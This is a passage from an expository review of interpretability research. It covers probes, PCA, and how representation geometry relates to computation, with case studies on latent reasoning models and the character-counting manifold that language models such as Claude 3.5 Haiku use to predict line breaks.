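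The model's activations contain a circle of months, but the model doesn't do the addition on it. The circles that play a part in the addition have periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there, that compute the sum for these periods in all the tasks they tested, including weekdays and hours. They could also change the model's answers about months by adjusting activations along directions from probes trained only on ordinary addition, though they had to make the adjusted values ten times as large as normal.

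### How freely a representation can vary

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how loosely representation and function are connected in a simple kind of network. It has two layers and no nonlinear step:

$$h=W_1x,\qquad \hat y=W_2h$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the input *x* to the hidden activation *h*, and $W_2$ maps *h* to the output $\hat y$. For any invertible matrix *Q*, we can replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The output stays the same because *Q* and its inverse cancel, but every hidden activation *h* becomes *Qh*.

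Suppose such a network's hidden activations for the four sentences about Paris and Madrid have a variance of 100 along the city direction and 25 along the truth direction. Let *Q* multiply values along the truth direction by 10, and let the second layer divide them by 10. The variance along the truth direction rises to 2,500, so PC1 switches from the city direction to the truth direction, but the network's outputs stay the same.

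Braun and colleagues derived formulas for every set of weights that solves a given task as well as possible. In general, these solutions allow almost any arrangement of the hidden activations. For a task about where items belong in a hierarchy, they constructed a perfect solution whose activations form the shape of an elephant. Conversely, changing only $W_2$ gives a different function with the same hidden activations.

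The freedom nearly disappears if we also require the weights to have the smallest possible sum of squares. All such solutions have the same dot products between hidden activations, so their hidden activations differ only by a rotation or reflection. In the hierarchy task, these dot products reflect both the hierarchy and the similarities between the inputs. If we instead keep the hidden activations and the second layer's weights small, the dot products reflect only the hierarchy.

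A network with one weight per layer shows what could push training towards such solutions. If the task is to copy the input, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both work perfectly, since each pair multiplies to 1. Noise in the input affects both equally. But if we add independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each weight, the output for an input of 1 has an error variance of about $(w_1^2+w_2^2)\sigma^2$, which is $2\sigma^2$ for the first solution and $100\sigma^2$ for the second. Braun and colleagues proved that, in their full setting, robustness to noise in the weights forces a network to use a task-specific representation, while robustness to noise in the inputs and good performance on new data do not.

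The proofs cover only linear networks, though simulations of nonlinear ones showed the same pattern. A ReLU layer allows less freedom, because the ReLU does not commute with an arbitrary *Q*. But one can still rescale each neuron by a positive factor and undo this in the next layer, which is enough to change the order of the principal components.

### Computing on encrypted data

In Braun and colleagues' networks, a linear probe can still read the relevant information from the hidden activations, because the second layer is itself linear. Lampinen and colleagues point out that computation doesn't require information to be linearly readable. In *homomorphic encryption*, for example, a computer calculates on encrypted data without decrypting them, and each step produces the encrypted form of the result that the ordinary calculation would give.

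A toy version for addition modulo 59 hides each number by adding a random key. With a key of 20, the number 15 becomes 35. With a key of 41, the number 30 becomes 12. Adding 35 and 12 gives 47, and subtracting the sum of the keys (61, or 2 modulo 59) gives 45, the correct total. If the keys are new and random each time, nobody without them can learn anything about the original numbers from 35, 12 and 47, however powerful the probe. Real schemes are much more complicated and can perform any calculation built from additions and multiplications.

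Nobody has shown that a trained network does this. Lampinen and colleagues note that such calculations are too slow for many practical purposes, and suggest that the need for efficiency may be one reason networks represent information more simply. The example shows only that a system can, in principle, compute with a feature at every step without any readable trace of it in its activations.

### Readable patterns in models that reason without words

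The opposite error is to find a readable pattern and assume that it explains the computation. Latent reasoning models are language models that feed activation vectors, called latent thoughts, back into themselves as input before answering, instead of writing out their reasoning. Earlier studies found suggestive patterns in these vectors. In Coconut, a method for training such models, the thoughts seemed to hold several paths through a graph at once and gradually settle on the right one. In CODI, another method, researchers could decode the intermediate results of arithmetic problems from the thoughts.

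*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both patterns in small models based on GPT-2, then looked for them in control models. The most important control had the same training stages as Coconut, but used fixed learned tokens in place of the fed-back activations. It also gradually settled on the right path. On arithmetic, researchers could decode correct intermediate results from it more often than from CODI. The patterns therefore can't be evidence that feeding activations back produces a search or a scratchpad.

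They then removed the thoughts altogether.

| Model | Graph task, with / without thoughts | Arithmetic, with / without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% / 97.8% | 35.7% / 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% / 80.0% | 41.8% / 25.6% |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4% / 95.6% | 26.4% / 21.4% |
| Coconut with shuffled training stages | 96.0% / 91.8% | 30.8% / 39.1% |

Coconut's apparent search through the graph barely affected its answers, although its thoughts strongly affected arithmetic. In the last row, removing the thoughts improved arithmetic.

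Aswal and colleagues calculated the directions in which a small change to a thought would affect the model's error most, to find out which part of the thought matters. Removing these few directions made every model worse at arithmetic, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. On the graph task, removing the calculated directions did no harm, but greatly amplifying them changed the answers of Coconut and the fixed-token control more often than amplifying random directions did. The thoughts could therefore influence those answers even though the models did not need them. Amplification by factors of up to 100 may push a model far outside its normal range, so the amplification result is weaker evidence about ordinary runs.

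Another weakness, the reverse of a probe's, is that the method finds directions that affect the output but does not identify what they represent. The models were small and used only six thoughts, so larger models may behave differently.

### Do trained networks converge?

One could object that real networks are not arbitrary. Researchers often find that separately trained networks, and even brains, have similar representations. Huh and others proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, which holds that models converge on a shared representation as they become more capable. If this is right, the elephants and encrypted networks are possible but irrelevant to real networks.

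Lampinen and colleagues consider two explanations for the similarity. Training may lead networks to a narrow range of solutions, for example because those are efficient, and the result about noise in the weights supports this. Alternatively, similarity scores may mostly reflect easy features, which have high variance in every network. In their experiments, networks trained on several hard features could look more like networks trained only on easy features than like other networks trained on the same hard ones. Two networks can therefore have a high similarity score even if they compute very different things.

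*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that two artefacts inflate the similarity scores usually used as evidence that networks' representations converge. The baseline similarity depends on the width of the networks, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. After correcting for both, the study found little evidence that the overall geometry converges, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

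In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* disputed the idea that only neighbourhoods converge, reporting that larger-scale relations between inputs also converge if the comparison does not require numerical distances to match. Convergence weakened at both small and large scales as the comparison required a more exact match. The two studies thus agree that exact geometry, which determines the principal components and their shares of the variance, converges least.

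Convergence makes it reasonable to expect that a grouping found in one model will appear in another, but we still can't safely infer an algorithm from a shape. The networks that Zhong and colleagues compared had converged on the same circles, and finding out how they used those circles still required measuring the networks' outputs and weights.

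## From geometry to mechanism: how a language model breaks lines

Researchers could check a proposed algorithm for the modular-addition networks by running the networks on every possible input. Nobody can do that for a commercial language model, but *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku performs one simple task. The model predicts where a new line starts in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and source code.

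The task is harder than it looks because the model receives only token numbers, with no information about each token's length. Suppose the lines have at most 50 characters and the current one is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 more characters including the space, so the model should output a line break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which needs only 4 and fits. Whether to break the line depends on the number of characters in the line so far (the *character count*), the line width and the length of the next word.

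Gurnee and colleagues made test data by removing the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapping it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### The probe suggests a line, PCA a curve

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about 5 characters. The simplest explanation would be that the model stores the count along one direction, with higher counts further along.

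However, the probe would do just as well on some curves. Suppose a network stored a number *t* as the point (cos *t*, sin *t*, *t*), which traces a helix. A probe that read only the third coordinate would have an $R^2$ of 1, but its score would not reveal the other two coordinates.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the layer-2 activations for each count and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95% of the variance. The averages formed a curve that resembled a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. Unlike the probe, PCA could show that the activations vary with the count along several directions.

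The curve alone is weak evidence of how the model counts, because the first six principal components of a long random walk also capture about 91% of its variance.

### Why a curve helps, and why it ripples

One advantage of a curve over a straight line is that it can keep the counts apart while their activations stay similar in length. If 150 counts lay along one direction, either neighbouring counts would be very close together or the highest counts would need enormous activations. Transformers also rescale activations before each layer uses them, which removes much of the difference in length between them.

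The spacing between activations matters even when a probe can recover the count from them. Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can*, studied two language models with about 30 billion parameters that count accurately up to a point and then fail. Linear probes could still recover the correct count when the models got it wrong, but the average activations for neighbouring high counts were 3 to 6 times closer together than those for neighbouring low counts.

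A curve also makes comparison easier. Attention compares two tokens using a dot product. If the count and the line width were single numbers, the dot product would multiply them, so a count of 42 would give 2,100 for a width of 50 and 3,360 for a width of 80. The product is larger when more room is left, so a large product does not mean the line is nearly full. If the count and the width are instead encoded as angles on a unit circle, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it depends only on the difference between the count and the width.

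A single circle would still be too crowded, because 150 counts would be only 2.4 degrees apart. Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to those of its close neighbours and perpendicular to all the others, but that takes far more than six dimensions. When the model packs the vectors into fewer dimensions, their similarity can't stay at zero as the counts get further apart. It falls below zero and then rises again, which makes the curve ripple.

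A closed curve in five dimensions shows how this happens:

$$v(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\left(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin2\theta\right)$$

The dot product of two points that are an angle Δ apart is

$$\frac{1+2\cos\Delta+2\cos2\Delta}{5}$$

With 150 counts spaced evenly around the curve, the similarity between two counts falls from 1 when they are equal to 0 when they are 30 apart. It reaches about −0.25 at 44 apart, returns to 0 at 60 and rises to 0.2 at 75. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern *ringing* and found it in the similarities between Haiku's average activations. It also appeared in a simulation in which 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted their nearest neighbours and repelled all the others.

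On this kind of curve, rotating the second and third coordinates by some angle, and the last two by twice that angle, moves every point the same distance along the curve. A single matrix can therefore add a fixed amount to every count. Most strongly curved arrangements do not allow this, but Haiku's curve is close to one that does. Waves like those in the example explained at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

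### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the top principal components of the count averages from the activations at an early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise.

They then changed the count in the sentence about aluminium. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation for a count of *c*, the edited activation is

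$$a'=a-\mu_{42}+\mu_c$$

They made this change at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers. Editing only the six dimensions found by PCA changed whether the model broke the line. The model therefore uses information in this subspace, but the intervention does not show which later parts of the model use it or how.

### An attention head compares two curves

The next step required the model's weights. In each attention head, a matrix $W_Q$ turns the current token's activation $x$ into a *query*, and a matrix $W_K$ turns each earlier token's activation $y$ into a *key*. The larger the dot product $(W_Qx)\cdot(W_Ky)$, the more information the head takes from that earlier token. Multiplying known vectors by these matrices therefore shows what the head compares.

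Haiku has a second curve, at line-break tokens, which represents the width of the line that has just ended. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for the possible widths and 150 for the possible character counts, then compared the two sets of probe vectors. In the residual stream, the vector for each count was most similar to the vector for the equal width, but the highest cosine similarity they report is only about 0.25.

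They then multiplied the vectors by the query and key matrices of one head, which they call a boundary head. The highest cosine similarity rose to about 1, and each count now matched a slightly larger width. The head in effect rotates one curve onto the other with a small offset. It therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width. The matrices of a random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

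The output of a single boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain, because it rises and falls as the end of the line approaches and is nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets, so their outputs change most at other distances.

| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
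| Head 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| Head 1 | 10–20 |
| Head 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the three is a curve with evenly spaced points. Two principal components hold 92% of its variance. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that there were others, because a single head could not produce enough curvature. When they repeated their interventions on this new curve, removing it mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks, and replacing the number of characters remaining changed the prediction in the aluminium sentence.

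### Whether the next word fits

The model still has to compare the characters remaining with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues took activations from about 90% of the way through the model, averaged them for each value of these two quantities, and applied PCA. The representations of the two quantities lay in perpendicular subspaces and were only slightly curved.

If we ignore the curvature, the activation is $ru+\ell v$, where *r* is the number of characters remaining, ℓ is the length of the next word, and *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions. Its dot product with $u-v$ is

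$$(ru+\ell v)\cdot(u-v)=r-\ell$$

The difference $r-\ell$ is 8 − 9 = −1 for "aluminum", which doesn't fit, and 8 − 4 = 4 for "tin", which does. The plane $r=\ell$ separates the two cases, so a later layer could tell them apart with a single weighted sum.

On real text, a plane obtained from the averages predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of its errors occurred because the calculation used the word that actually followed, while the model was uncertain about the next word. This accuracy is weaker evidence than the interventions on the earlier steps.

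### How the model builds the count

Gurnee and colleagues also traced the character count back to the embeddings, which contain information about each token's length. The combined output of five attention heads in layer 0 predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raised this to 0.97.

Each of these heads attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. An average token has about four characters, so a head that switches after four tokens starts with an estimate of about 16 characters. Its estimate rises later in the line, and it adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The heads switch at different points, and their nearly straight outputs add up to a curve.

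This account led to a test that changed the input text instead of the activations. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the line length. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line correctly.

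They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely token, but a few, mostly from code, disrupted the prediction badly. Many of these also changed the heads' attention substantially. The researchers changed only the text, so these results don't rely on edited activations, which may be unlike anything the model normally produces.

### Choosing what to probe for

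Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task using only probes and activation patching, but made little progress. In hindsight, they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the token's position and the line width. They also hadn't expected the width to be present only at line breaks, and they started with probes that look for a single direction.

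They used dictionary features to find the right quantities. A *dictionary feature* is one of the many directions that a sparse autoencoder or a similar network learns. Nobody chooses the features' meanings in advance, so researchers must infer each one from the inputs that activate the feature.

The researchers used a dictionary of 10 million features to trace which features strengthened or weakened others as the model predicted a line break. They found separate groups of features for the character count, the line width and the characters remaining. Ten features covered the character count, each active over a limited range, such as 35–55 or 45–65. For most counts, two of these features were active at once, one weakening as the next grew stronger, which suggested that together they approximated a continuous curve.

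The features were not easy to interpret either. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text with controlled line widths. Features also split a single curve into many pieces, which makes the explanation longer than necessary. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found similar behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B, where each feature covered a small part of a manifold and only the whole group revealed its shape.

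An autoencoder may also keep adding features along a curve. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) showed that this can slightly reduce its training loss, but may keep it from learning rarer features. Gurnee and colleagues saw little sign of this, since dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into similar ranges, though some features split further by line width.

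Even with the right features, the geometric analysis took researchers a lot of time. It was feasible because the character count is a known number that they could vary, unlike most concepts. They did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens. Outsiders can't inspect Haiku's weights, so independent checks have to use other models.

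### The curve in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the curve in seven open models, using text with lines of 150 characters. At each layer they fitted a probe for the character count, then applied PCA to the average activations at the layer where the probe did best.

| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in first three components | Line breaks predicted |
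|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% | – |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% | 64–75% (all Gemma 3 models tested) |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 12–20% (all GPT-2 sizes) |

The models with high probe scores had smooth curves ordered by character count. For every model except GPT-2, the first three components explained more than the 83% of variance expected for a random walk. But the probes were less accurate than on Haiku, none was most accurate in the first two layers, and the fourth to sixth components had a less consistent shape. Probe scores were also a poor guide to performance. The two Pythia models had similar scores, but the larger one predicted far more line breaks.

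If every line has the same width, a probe also cannot distinguish the character count from the number of characters remaining. With 150-character lines, for example, the number remaining is always 150 minus the count. Sinii and Balagansky did not intervene on the models, and they describe their probe results as correlational.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They found a helix at layer 5, with three components accounting for 96.8% of the variance of the averages. Removing those components made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. This confirms in an open model that the curve's subspace matters for breaking lines.

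Their next experiment complicates this account. They trained a small set of additional weights in two ways. One version learned to predict line breaks, and the other learned only to move the activations closer to an ideal helix. The table shows how far each model's line breaks were from the right place on average, and how much of the variation in activations along the helix's three directions was explained by an ideal helix.

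| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average error | Fit to an ideal helix ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 characters | 0.69 |
| Trained to predict line breaks | 4.6 characters | 0.73 |
| Trained only to improve the helix | 7.3 characters | 0.93 |

Training on the helix alone almost halved the error, so the shape matters. But ordinary training reduced the error more while hardly changing the helix. When Todd and colleagues copied the helix from either trained version into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes outside the helix's three directions.

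*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a smooth spiral in Gemma 3 4B at layers 18 to 22, much later than in Haiku. But interventions on the count subspace had a stronger effect in layers 0 to 5, where the averages looked more like a line squashed at one end. Choosing a layer by how neat its PCA plot looked would have missed the layers where interventions had the strongest effect.

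Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested whether other ordered quantities also lie on curves, using two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. For column numbers in tables and the depth of nested brackets, one component held over 90% of the variance of the averages. Indentation needed two or three, and the size of numbers needed four or five with no clear order. For brackets, the main component may mostly show whether a token is inside any brackets at all, rather than how deep it is, because in the Gemma model they examined most closely, depth 0 stood apart while depths 2 to 10 had nearly identical directions. Bassi and Tomar tested whether removing these directions affected probes, but not whether it affected the models' output.

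The evidence from these open models mostly concerns the curve. The evidence for the rotation by boundary heads, and for the plane that separates words that fit from words that don't, still comes mainly from the study of Haiku.

### Finding a curve of years

Gurnee and colleagues found their curve by averaging the activations for each count, which works well when a researcher can generate plenty of text for every value. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduced a method that finds a curve from ordinary labelled examples, in which many other features also vary.

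An ordinary probe predicts the label *z*, such as a year. Modell's Manifold Probe also learns which function of the label is easiest to predict, by minimising

$$\sum_i\big(f(z_i)-w\cdot x_i-b\big)^2+\lambda_w\lVert w\rVert^2+\lambda_f\int f''(z)^2\,dz$$

The last term favours smooth functions. The function *f* must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise the method could choose *f* = 0 and predict it perfectly. After finding one function, the method looks for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. For example, if a network stored dates on a circle, no linear probe could read the date accurately at every point on the circle, but this method could find the sine and cosine of the date's angle.

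The second stage predicts the activations from each function $f_k$, which gives the direction $u_k$ that the network uses to represent it. The curve is then

$$\phi(z)=u_1f_1(z)+u_2f_2(z)+\dots+u_df_d(z)$$

Modell applied this to Llama-2-7b, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. At layer 16, the most predictable function was almost the same as the release year. Combinations of the five most predictable functions roughly separated the decades, which a single direction for the year would not have revealed.

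To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell added $100\,\phi(z)$ to the activation at the last token of a title and asked the model when the work came out. Steering made the model more likely to give a year within two years of the target, although success varied considerably with the target year. Modell compared the steered model with the unmodified one, so the experiment does not show whether following the curve works better than pushing along a straight direction for the year.

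The method needs a lot of data, perhaps tens of thousands of examples for a large model, and the steering experiment took about 100 hours of GPU time. Steering at the title worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade the work came out, and had no effect from about layer 20 onward. The functions of the year were still about as predictable in those later layers, but attention had probably already copied the year to the position where the model produces its answer.
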